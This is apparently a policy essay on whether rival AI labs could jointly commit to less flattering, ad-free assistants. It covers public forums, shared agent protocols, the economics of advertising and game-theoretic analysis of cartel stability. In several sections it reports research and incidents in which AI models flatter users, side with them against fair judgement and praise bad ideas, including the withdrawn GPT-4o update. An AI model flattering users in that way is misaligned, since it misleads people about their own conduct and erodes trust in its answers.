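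Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's names a product that any of the six companies changed as a result. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* does credit that earlier event with helping the company's designers choose a more neutral default for AI agents, and with guiding features that tell users when AI is at work. Meta last updated its page on the 2025 forum in March 2026, four months after the event, and says that putting public input into practice can take time. Some effect may still appear, but there is no public evidence of one so far.

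It's also unclear how much the companies would have had to give up. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* listed better "product market fit" among the expected benefits, along with users' trust and, eventually, industry standards. Participants asked for control and disclosure, which a company may well want to offer anyway to persuade people to share their credit card details, whereas an assistant that challenges its users is harder to sell.

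The forum shows that companies can consult the public together about product direction, but it provides little evidence of whether they would follow the answer against their own interests. Alice Siu, one of the organisers, seems to have had modest expectations of voluntary efforts. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), published two months before the forum met, she wrote that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and asked policymakers to create incentives for public deliberation. Stanford has since planned a second forum with more companies. It also scheduled a symposium for July 2026 that was meant to lead to industry-wide recommendations, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*.

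### Why labs share technical protocols so readily

The labs that stayed out of the Stanford forum were quick to cooperate on technical standards for agents. In December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which develops these shared standards. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, hosts it.

Machina Nova's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google team up on shared agent standards* described the three tools the collaboration started with. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way for models to connect to other software, such as the workplace messaging app Slack. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. The payments company Block contributed Goose, an agent that runs on the user's own computer.

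Suppose five assistants need to work with 1,000 apps. Without a common protocol, developers must write a separate connector for every pair, or 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 connectors. With one, each assistant and each app needs to support the protocol only once, which takes 5 + 1,000 = 1,005 implementations. Every lab gets an assistant that can do more, and every new member makes the protocol more useful to the rest. A lab that drops it mostly hurts itself, because its assistant loses access to the apps.

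Limits on product features work in almost the opposite way. If four labs stop their models from flattering people, a fifth lab whose model still flatters doesn't lose access to anything, and it may gain the users who miss being flattered. Its potential gain grows as the other labs keep the agreement more faithfully.

A protocol also does not specify what a product is for. An AI companion could use the Model Context Protocol as easily as a research assistant could. The foundation's success shows that these rivals can work together, but it is poor evidence that they would accept limits on popular features.

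A few reasoning tools benefit from compatibility. If every assistant could read and contribute to the same collection of notes on misleading claims, each new participant would make the collection more useful to the others. A common citation format would have a similar benefit, because it would let one company's checker inspect another company's answers. Labs might agree on this kind of shared infrastructure quite easily, and it may be the most realistic place to start, although a shared format would not oblige any lab to show the notes to users.

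### Should labs decide together how people reason?

Even a successful agreement might be bad. Hundreds of millions of people take advice from a handful of assistants, which is tolerable partly because the assistants come from different companies. If the companies adopt the same rules, a mistake in those rules affects all their users at once.

Suppose someone checks an answer with three assistants, each of which is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If their errors come from following the same mistaken rule, they are all wrong one time in ten, and their agreement makes the user more confident in the wrong answer.

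Real assistants are less independent than that, because labs train them on similar text by similar methods. For instance, the six that Hewitt and colleagues tested barely differed in their effects on opinion. An agreement would therefore remove less variety than calculated, but it would make variety harder to recover.

Evans and colleagues accepted that any mechanism for judging truth will make errors, and worried that an official one could gradually freeze people's beliefs. They proposed forbidding only egregious untruths, leaving systems free to propose unconventional theories, and not tying new rulings too closely to old ones. This seems right for facts that someone can eventually check. A low minimum standard leaves room for several competing tools above it, and one of them may expose an error that the others share. Competition helps much less if every lab trains for the same flawed test,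 so there should be more than one tester, using different methods.

Political bias is harder to deal with. A rule that models must present both sides of disputed questions requires someone to decide which questions count as disputed. Plenty of people dispute whether vaccines cause autism, and a standard that treated this as an open question would mislead users. But a committee that is too quick to treat questions as settled will favour its members' views.

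Governments may also want to influence a joint standard. President Trump threatened the leading labs with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development, as Austin recounts, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of them when they signed the September accord. That dispute was about the pace of development, but officials willing to use such threats could also use them to influence what models say about politics. A joint standard would let them pressure one committee instead of half a dozen companies.

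Open audits are the usual reply. If outsiders can read the rules, inspect how a tool reached its verdicts and rerun the tests, they can show when it is biased. That would make bias more embarrassing, and perhaps rarer. But an audit can't settle what the neutral answer would have been if the auditors disagree about it, and exposing political pressure doesn't ensure that anyone resists it.

Audits are more effective against misplaced trust. An early tool that people already trust can be hard to displace, and Forethought worries that it could entrench itself further by recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. A joint endorsement from the leading labs would make this worse by giving a tool a reputation it hadn't yet earned. A record that people can inspect gives them a way to settle arguments about which tool deserves their trust.

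Forethought also argues that careful developers shouldn't hold back, because some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway. That is a good reason to build early, but it doesn't justify having all the big labs endorse the same product. The labs could fund several products and put an expiry date on any endorsement. Neither precaution would address another of Forethought's concerns, that people who rely on such tools may get worse at thinking critically without them.

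Another question is what gives the labs the right to decide. Austin argues that AI governance should be representative, transparent and accountable, and that the labs' planned standards authority falls short. The labs modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees that body, and no such agency would oversee the labs' version. Austin was writing about safety, but the complaint seems stronger when applied to how people form their opinions, including opinions of AI companies.

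The labs could answer that they already make these choices, separately and often privately, and that a published agreement would at least give critics something to read. That's true, but while the labs choose separately, a user who dislikes one lab's choices can switch to another.

Public input is a better way for rival labs to steer their products together. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project have already asked about 1,000 people to help draft principles for an AI model. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested a way to involve many more, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The 746 participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. On average, the representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between giving views to a single model and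 taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

With this method, representatives had more influence when their instructions told them to be wordier or less cooperative, so people who know how to write instructions could get more than their fair say in the outcome.

Whoever organises a consultation also chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments. The paper is about the pace of development, but such an assembly could also decide whether assistants should argue with their users by default. That is a question of values, and the public has as much right as anyone to decide it. The assembly's decisions would not change which factual claims are true, and a lab could still ignore them.

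These replies work well enough for some kinds of agreement. Testing on questions with known answers and funding several independent builders both carry little risk of imposing an outlook. The replies are much weaker for a detailed common standard on contested political or moral questions. The labs would do better to leave those questions out of the agreement and keep answering them differently.

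## What does a lab gain or lose by joining?

A lab that joined an agreement on product direction could expect some goodwill from customers, staff and officials, and some protection from rivals whose products flatter users more. It would also risk losing users and advertising income, and would find it harder to change its plans. Whether joining is worthwhile depends mostly on who pays the lab and whether they can tell an accurate answer from a pleasing one.

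### The gains

The most obvious gain is users' trust. People tell assistants about their health, money and marriages, and may stay with one they believe acts in their interest.

Businesses are more dependable customers for accuracy because they can often check it. A software company soon finds out if code doesn't run. Anthropic has done well selling to businesses. By February 2026, Claude Code and Cowork, its products for programming and office work, had brought in at least $1 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT*. But businesses pay for accuracy in their own work. A retailer that rents a model to run its shopping assistant mainly wants sales, and may be happy for the assistant to flatter shoppers.

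An agreement might also help a lab recruit. Skilled AI researchers can choose their employer, and some care what it builds. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, commercialisation and Sam Altman's leadership (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*). Those disagreements were mostly not about product direction, but a researcher who dislikes working on advertising could leave for similar reasons.

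Joining is less certain to earn a lab goodwill with regulators. Labs could cite an agreement as a reason not to legislate, but if that worked, labs that hadn't signed would avoid regulation too. Officials may also dislike what the labs agree on, as President Trump's threats over the pace of development showed.

A lab can get most of these benefits by improving its own product, and it probably gets more of them if its rivals don't follow, because it then stands out. But it needs its rivals to join if it wants protection from losing users to them. Suppose a lab with 100 million users stops its model from flattering people, and 8 million leave. Six million go to a more flattering rival, and 2 million use assistants less. If every lab had made the same change, the lab would have lost only the 2 million. The agreement would therefore save it 6 million users, or fewer if a popular rival stays out.

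### The costs

OpenAI's finances give a rough idea of what lost engagement might cost. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that ChatGPT's advertising revenue rose from an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday shopping season to $3 billion just after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). OpenAI projects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. If a more argumentative ChatGPT lost 5% of its conversations, and advertising revenue fell in proportion, OpenAI would lose $100 million a year at the lower rate. Losing 1% of its other revenue would cost about three times as much. Cancelled subscriptions may therefore be the bigger risk for now, even at a lab that sells advertisements.

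That could change quickly. Babu (2026) reported in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* that the advertisements were earning at an annual rate of only about $100 million in late March, so the rate rose twentyfold in eight months. In April OpenAI expected to make $2.5 billion from advertisements during 2026, according to The Daily Upside. The $3 billion rate brings in only $250 million a month, so the company will almost certainly miss that target by a wide margin. A lab that is behind on its advertising target, with investors who expect growth, will be reluctant to sign anything that might slow its growth further.

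An agreement could also delay releases if it required models to pass an outside test before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic released competing flagship models in the same week of February 2026, so even a two-week wait would put a lab at a disadvantage.

A less obvious risk of joining is legal exposure. A lab that measures how often its model flatters people in distress creates a record that a lawyer may later request. Strauss, Moure and colleagues argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) that AI companies have economic and reputational reasons to underplay problems with products already in use, and that disclosing data on those problems may expose them to lawsuits. Only 4% of the company papers they examined dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and the medical or financial use of AI. But the figure for leading universities was 6%, so fear of lawsuits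 can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues suggest some legal protection for companies that open their data to researchers. A lab's lawyers might want the same protection before the lab joins a public testing scheme.

Finally, a lab that joins gives up some freedom to change its plans. That freedom is worth most to labs that haven't yet worked out how to make money.

### Accuracy that customers can't see

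Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, since few drivers know whether the old part needed replacing. Much of the advice people get from an AI assistant is also a credence good.

Suppose someone asks an assistant 500 questions a year and notices one in ten of its errors. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, it makes 50 errors and the user notices five. If it is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 25 and the user notices two or three. The same user notices a warm, approving tone in every answer. A lab may therefore get almost nothing for spending heavily to halve its error rate, but it is rewarded straight away for spending a little on charm.

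Experiments suggest that people prefer flattery when they can't see how it harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to talk to an AI model about a real conflict they'd had with someone. Some talked to a model modified to take the user's side, and others to one modified not to. The flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

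People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than other participants did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. This preference is a problem for any lab that hopes to earn trust by being accurate.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version in *Science* under the same title, adding an experiment on whether it matters who people think is advising them. Participants read the same replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Flattery affected people's judgement of the conflict about equally in both groups. In another experiment, it made no difference whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. So an agreement that only required labs to disclose that an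 AI is speaking, or to make it sound neutral, would probably do little about flattery. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective.

Flattery is common to several companies' products. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave them 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

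The experiments with participants covered only a single exchange, and participants were asked whether they would come back, but nobody checked whether they did. Someone who keeps following bad advice for a year may eventually notice that it is bad. But each participant saw only one version of the model, and most people use an assistant the same way. They rarely take the same personal problem to a blunter assistant and compare the answers.

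Business customers reduce this difficulty but don't remove it. Labs hardly need an agreement to make their models better at coding or accounting, because customers can see mistakes in that work and will pay to avoid them. An agreement could do more to improve personal and political advice, where few customers can check the answers and a lab may gain by flattering them.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

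On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's explanation, published the following week, is the best evidence from inside a lab of how commercial feedback can produce flattery. The company had added a new training signal based on whether users rated answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, went ahead with the update.

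OpenAI made a flattering product without anyone needing to decide to, because staff followed measurements of what users liked and flattery scored well on them. A shared test for sycophancy would have helped, because the testers who had doubts would have had a score to weigh against the favourable ones.

The episode also shows that market pressure can curb flattery, at least when it's blatant enough to become a joke. OpenAI withdrew the update without any agreement with its rivals. The milder flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments is a harder problem, because the people who received it thought they were getting good advice.

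Removing flattery can also anger customers. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. So many people complained about losing the old model that OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Their reasons included work habits built around the old model, but many said they missed its warmth.

### The advertising dispute

Advertising is the closest thing to a test of whether labs will limit how they earn money for the sake of what their products do. OpenAI was wary of it at first. In May 2024, Altman called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort", according to Storyboard18.

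Competition then delayed OpenAI's advertising plan. In early December 2025 the company declared a "code red" and put its resources into improving ChatGPT, PPC Land reported. On 16 January 2026 it announced that it would start testing advertisements in the United States, two days after Google had said it had no current plans for them in Gemini (Fortune, 2026).

The terms of OpenAI's advertising test were fairly restrictive. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) limited the test to adults on the free service and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Advertisements would be clearly labelled, appear below the answer and not influence it. OpenAI promised not to sell users' data to advertisers, and to keep advertisements away from health, mental health and politics during the test. It also wrote that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

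Friar defended the decision at Davos a few days later by arguing that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026).

Anthropic replied in early February with *Claude is a space to think*, promising that Claude would stay free of advertisements, sponsored links and paid product placements. The company argued that if a user mentions having trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisers would look for the most likely cause, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. It added that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would encourage a company to maximise how long people stay and how often they return. It also warned that such incentives tend to expand once revenue targets depend on them.

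Anthropic also bought television time during the Super Bowl, the American football final. One spot showed a man asking an AI therapist how to talk to his mother. After some bland advice, the therapist recommended a dating app for meeting older women. The slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman called the campaign "funny" but "clearly dishonest", and wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" while OpenAI had to reach billions who can't afford a subscription. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said, implausibly, that the advertisement wasn't about any other company.

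Altman had a point about the therapist commercial, which showed a product doing the opposite of what OpenAI had promised, which was to keep advertisements out of answers and away from conversations about mental health. His argument about access is also serious, because if labs agreed to give up advertising, some people who can't pay might get a worse assistant or more limited use of it. Anthropic conceded that its choice involved trade-offs and that other companies might reasonably choose differently.

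Anthropic's prediction that advertising would expand has held up better. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), its advertising system could in some countries use a person's wider ChatGPT activity as well as the current conversation, depending on their settings. OpenAI also planned to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. But the January announcement had already mentioned personalisation and a way to turn it off, and OpenAI says it still labels advertisements and keeps them separate from answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers in October.

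Google has moved in the same direction, and by April 2026 its chief business officer was open to advertisements in Gemini. Google DeepMind has since sought an engineering director to build them, Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*. The job involves models that infer from several messages when someone may want to buy something. The listing also says that paid content should be clearly distinguishable. After journalists asked about the listing, Google replaced "Ads" in the job title with "Monetization" but didn't change the description. It has announced no launch date. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, attributes the plan to pressure on Google's older search advertising and the rising cost of running AI.

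Claude appears to have stayed free of advertisements, though Anthropic did not rule out adding them later. It wrote that it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision.

### Restraint as a selling point

Anthropic's pledge not to run advertisements covered only its own product, and it was valuable as marketing because OpenAI was doing the opposite. If OpenAI and Google had given up advertisements too, Anthropic would have lost that marketing advantage. An agreement would therefore both help and hurt a lab that wins customers through restraint, because its rivals would lose income but it would no longer stand out.

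The pledge also cost Anthropic little, since the company makes most of its money from businesses. That makes it weak evidence that a lab would give up income it already relies on, though the pledge could still be sincere. It's unclear whether the pledge won many customers. Claude Code and Cowork were already selling well, and a company that buys a coding tool probably doesn't care much whether the free chatbot shows ads.

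Anthropic's example did not spread either. OpenAI started showing advertisements within days of the campaign, and Google became more interested in them over the following months. By late March, OpenAI (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". The company didn't explain how it measured trust, and six weeks is a short time for users to lose it. But if the finding is even roughly right, users did not punish OpenAI enough to make Anthropic's approach worth copying.

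The dispute also shows the value of staying free to change course. If OpenAI had joined a pact against advertising in 2024, when Altman disliked the idea, it would now have to break the pact or give up at least $2 billion a year. Google said only that it had "no current plans", which committed it to nothing. All three companies, including the one that presented its restraint as a matter of principle, kept the right to change their minds.

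### How incentives differ between labs

A lab that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when a subscriber chats for another hour, but it has to pay for the computing power. It therefore has some reason to give short, useful answers, though flattery may still help it win renewals. A lab that charges businesses by volume is tempted to give longer answers, because they earn it more.

A lab funded by advertising generally gains from more use, but its incentives also depend on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI reported in August that in most ChatGPT campaigns advertisers were bidding for clicks or for results such as sales. This gives it more reason to turn conversations towards shopping than to prolong them. If it keeps advertisements away from politics, as it promised for the initial test, political conversations bring in no advertising money directly. It could then add opposing arguments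 to those conversations without losing much revenue, unless they put people off the whole product.

Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Such a developer could easily agree to public tests, because testers can keep an exact copy of the model and run it again. But it can't make promises about what other companies will build with it. Strauss and colleagues point out that many of the safeguards in a lab's own app may be missing when outside developers use the same model through the lab's servers. A lab has even less control over open weights, because anyone with the right skills can train the flattery back in.

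A new entrant has few users to lose and needs a reason for people to try it. Good results on a respected public test could provide one, especially if the established labs did badly. The cost of testing would be a bigger worry for an entrant than for an established lab. A $2 million certification would be trivial for OpenAI, but it would take a tenth of the income of a company that earns $20 million. An entrant might also prefer to stay outside the agreement and attract users who are dissatisfied with its rivals.

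### Which terms each lab would sign

No lab has publicly had to accept or refuse terms like these as a package, so the table is a judgement based on labs' incentives, on the assumption that their main rivals would sign too.

| Type of lab | Public tests of accuracy and flattery | Labelled ads that don't affect answers | Less flattery by default | No advertising income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded by subscriptions and business customers | Yes | Yes, at no cost | Probably | Yes, if it already has none |
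| Funded by advertising | Accuracy yes, flattery reluctantly | Yes | Only a weak version | No |
| Open-weight developer | Yes | For its own app only | For its own app only | Depends on its other income |
| New entrant | Yes, if cheap | Yes | Probably not | Unlikely to rule it out |

OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any row, because subscriptions and business customers still bring in most of its money but advertising is growing fast. On current figures, it could afford to reduce flattery if Google and Anthropic did the same. It might be less willing in two years, which is a reason to ask it soon.

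The labs would most readily agree to keep advertisements separate from answers. OpenAI already promises this, Google's job listing suggests a similar policy, and Anthropic has no advertisements to separate. For the same reason, the clause would change very little. Public tests of accuracy would also attract most labs, and would do more good because customers can't judge accuracy for themselves. A ban on advertising income would mainly attract labs that don't earn any.

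OpenAI and Anthropic might also both sign a promise not to optimise for time spent, since OpenAI already makes that promise and Anthropic objects to the practice. The promise would limit product direction less than it seems to, because a lab could keep it while training its model on users' thumbs-up ratings, and so produce a model much like the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

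## When does it pay to break the agreement?

A lab that has signed an agreement still has to decide, with every new model, whether to keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when the lab does better by keeping it. Economists developed most of the relevant theory to explain price-fixing, and later writers adapted it to AI labs that race each other at the expense of safety. Some of this theory fits poorly with agreements on what products are for.

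### A single round

Suppose two labs have agreed to stop training their assistants to flatter people. The table gives one lab's quarterly profit, in made-up units.

| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab keeps the agreement** | 10 | 3 |
| **Lab breaks it** | 16 | 6 |

The lab earns more by breaking the agreement whatever the rival does. It earns 16 instead of 10 if the rival keeps the agreement, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival breaks it. The rival faces the same figures, so both break the agreement and earn 6 each, though they could have earned 10 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They use "defection" to mean breaking an agreement for private gain while others keep it.

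Signing a document doesn't help, because it doesn't change the profits. In a single round, the agreement would hold only if someone outside fined a lab more than 6 for breaking it.

### The same choice every quarter

But labs compete quarter after quarter, so each can base its conduct on what the other did before. The simplest rule, which economists call a grim trigger, is to keep the agreement until someone breaks it and then flatter users forever.

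Whether the threat works depends on how much a lab values future profit. The lab's discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values profit one period later relative to profit now. If δ is 0.95, $1 next quarter is worth 95 cents today, and $1 the quarter after that is worth 0.95², or about 90 cents.

A lab that keeps the agreement earns 10 every quarter. In today's money that is 10 × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 10 ÷ (1 − δ). A lab that breaks it earns 16 once and 6 in every later quarter, which is worth 16 + 6δ ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

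10 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 16 − 10δ, so δ must be at least 0.6. The same steps with other profits give the general rule:

δ ≥ (gain from breaking alone − gain from keeping) ÷ (gain from breaking alone − gain after collapse).

A lab with a discount factor below 0.6 would rather have $1 now than $1.60 in three months. Few solvent companies are that impatient, so the agreement looks safe on these figures.

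*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, uses the same kind of condition to work out in which industries firms can keep prices high without discussing it. The report adds that carrying out the threat must be in the other firms' interest. That is true here, because a lab whose rival flatters users earns 6 by flattering them too and only 3 by holding out.

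The agreement looks less safe if rivals are slow to notice a breach. If they take two quarters, a lab that breaks the agreement earns 16 twice before it collapses, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.6, so δ must be at least 0.775. If they take a year, δ must be at least 0.88.

A firm also cares less about a price war if it may not be around to suffer it. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a market in which, with some probability each period, an innovation wipes out the existing firms. This has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor, δ, by the chance of surviving the period. For a lab with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 25% chance each quarter that the market is overturned, the result is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. That is high enough to make the agreement worth keeping if rivals notice a breach at once (the minimum is 0.6), but not if they take two quarters (0.775). In profits, keeping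 the agreement is worth 34.8 to this lab, while breaking it is worth 30.9 if rivals notice at once and 38.0 if they take two quarters.

A 25% chance each quarter that the market ends is rather high. It gives the market less than a one-in-three chance of lasting a year, yet a rival's new model can top the rankings without ruining everyone else. If the chance were below about 18%, the lab would pass both tests. Growth also helps by making later profits larger. If profits grew by 10% a quarter, the figure of 0.71 would rise to 0.78, just enough to pass, though Ivaldi and colleagues warn that growing markets also attract new competitors. Whether an invented lab passes therefore means little, but slow detection and an uncertain future clearly make each other's effects worse.

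The example also makes the optimistic assumption that a lab that breaks the agreement ends up no better off than its rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that have agreed to develop AI more slowly. They found that a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead, because its rival finds out and starts racing too late to erase it. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the slower pace can last only if firms' hidden progress becomes known soon enough.

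A lab could gain a lasting lead of this kind by attracting users. Someone whose assistant remembers two years of conversations may not switch back when the other labs start flattering too. If the lab that broke the agreement still earned 8 after the agreement collapsed, instead of 6, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, even if the other labs detected the breach instantly.

### More labs, and labs that never sign

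To show how the number of firms affects an agreement, economists usually use the example of firms that sell an identical product at an agreed high price. If n firms share the market equally, each earns 1/n of the total profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole market for one period, and then a price war cuts everyone's profit to zero. By the general rule, the agreement holds only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two firms and about 0.83 for six, because a firm with a sixth of the market gains more by undercutting and loses less in the price war than a firm with half. The lab with an effective discount factor of 0.71 could keep an agreement among three firms, which needs 0.67, but not among four, which needs 0.75.

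Agreements are harder to sustain when market shares are unequal. Ivaldi and colleagues show that in a two-firm market, a firm with a tenth of the sales needs a discount factor of at least 0.9 to keep to the agreement. A lab with few users is therefore more likely to defect than the market leader.

The 0.83 figure is not a reliable estimate for six AI labs. Their assistants aren't identical, so a lab that went back to flattery would win only some of its rivals' users. But product differences also make a defector's own users harder to win back, so Ivaldi and colleagues judge the overall effect ambiguous. In the price example, a collapse wipes out all profit even with two firms, so adding competitors can't make it worse. Where adding competitors does make a collapse worse, firms have more reason to avoid it.

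Some evidence suggests that the number of firms matters in practice. Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007), in *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, found that the European Commission rarely worried about unspoken coordination in merger cases, and when it did, the market usually had two firms of similar size. This shows where officials expected coordination, which may not be where it happened. AI labs would also have the advantage of a written agreement, if the law allows one.

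A lab that never signs poses a different problem because it has no promise to break. It attracts users whom the signatories annoy, and the signatories' only direct response is to start flattering people again. Suppose such an outsider reduces the profit from keeping the agreement from 10 to 8. A signatory that breaks the agreement earns 14 instead of 16, because it shares the users who want flattery with the outsider. If the profit after collapse is still 6, the threshold is (14 − 8) ÷ (14 − 6), or 0.75. If the outsider is popular enough to reduce the profit from keeping the agreement to 6, the threshold is 1, and the agreement fails however patient the signatories are.

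Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that firms can't sustain collusion where entry is easy. Training a leading model is expensive, which keeps most newcomers out. But anyone can download an open-weight model and turn it into a charming companion, so entry is easy in the part of the market that the agreement would leave open.

Agreements are easier to sustain when firms meet in several markets. In one of Ivaldi and colleagues' examples, two firms have one market to themselves and share a second with a third firm. Sustaining high prices in the second market alone would take a discount factor of 0.67, but the two firms can sustain them in both markets with 0.6, because either one would lose its profits in both if it cheated. The big labs also meet in several areas, including coding tools, shared protocols and the exchange of security warnings. But a lab's threat to stop sharing security warnings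 if a rival made its chatbot too friendly would be hard to believe.

### Telling a breach from bad luck

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) argued that policing an agreement is mainly a problem of information. Firms that had fixed a price often couldn't see what their rivals actually charged, so they had to infer secret discounts from the customers they lost, even though customers also leave for other reasons.

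Stigler showed that a discount can't stay secret if enough people get it. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100, and is practically certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. By this reasoning, a lab with hundreds of millions of users can't hide a change in its assistant, and its rivals can open an account and look. But they can't easily tell whether the change breaches the agreement. A model may become more agreeable because its maker wanted more users or, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because staff followed measurements without noticing the effect on the model.

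Cheating is easier to detect with more observations. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 by chance. A player who loses 20 might just be unlucky, but if they lose 400 out of 1,000, when the expected number is 300, the die is almost certainly loaded. Similarly, rivals who put thousands of test questions to each other's models could detect quite a small rise in average flattery, and do so in days instead of quarters. This testing would work less well against a lab that flattered selectively, for instance only when a subscriber seemed about to cancel.

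Cheating also gains a seller less when its rivals share information. In one of Stigler's calculations, ten sellers have 100 regular buyers, each with a 90% chance of staying with the same seller. A seller that cheats can add about 5% to its sales at the expense of each rival, or about half in all, before any rival has grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals pool their records, it can gain only 29% in all.

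Stigler thought firms could also collude on things other than price if they could identify a policy that clearly suited them all. He argued that their common interest is obvious when they lobby for a favourable law, but far from obvious when they choose "directions of research". An agreement on product direction is close to the research case. Two labs could both intend to keep it and still disagree about whether a gentler tone breaks it.

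Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how firms might maintain an agreement to restrict output when they can't tell cheating from a fall in demand. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean either. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output.

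In this model no firm ever cheats, and the firms know that every low price comes from weak demand. They carry out the punishment anyway, because if they let low prices pass, a firm could overproduce without being punished. So occasional breakdowns are part of a working agreement and don't necessarily mean that it has failed.

Suppose the two labs decide to end the agreement permanently if either loses more than a certain share of its users in a quarter. If bad luck alone causes such a loss in one quarter out of ten, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement rises from 0.6 to 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67. A temporary suspension would lose less of the agreement's benefit after a false alarm. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no delay in detection, a two-quarter suspension is enough to deter a breach, since the lab gains 6 and then loses 4 in each of the two quarters. With a discount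 factor of 0.71, the suspension has to last three quarters.

But a price is much easier to change and change back than an assistant's personality. Many users who had grown used to GPT-4o were angry when OpenAI withdrew it. If labs made their assistants flattering for six months as a punishment, they would then have to remove the flattery, and might not dare. Green and Porter also assumed a stable industry in which firms sell the same product and choose only how much to make, and none of that is true of AI.

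Bernheim and Madsen (2014), in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels*, point out that members of real cartels do cheat deliberately, and that the others often don't punish it even when they find out. Standard models of repeated competition explain neither fact. This is mildly encouraging for the labs, since an agreement may survive more cheating than the grim trigger allows.

### When each lab would rather comply

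All of this assumes that a lab is better off breaking the agreement while its rival keeps it. If the payoff for doing so were 9 instead of the 16 in the table, the problem would be much easier. When the rival keeps the agreement, the lab would earn 10 by keeping it too and only 9 by breaking it. When the rival breaks it, the lab would still do better by breaking it too, earning 6 instead of 3.

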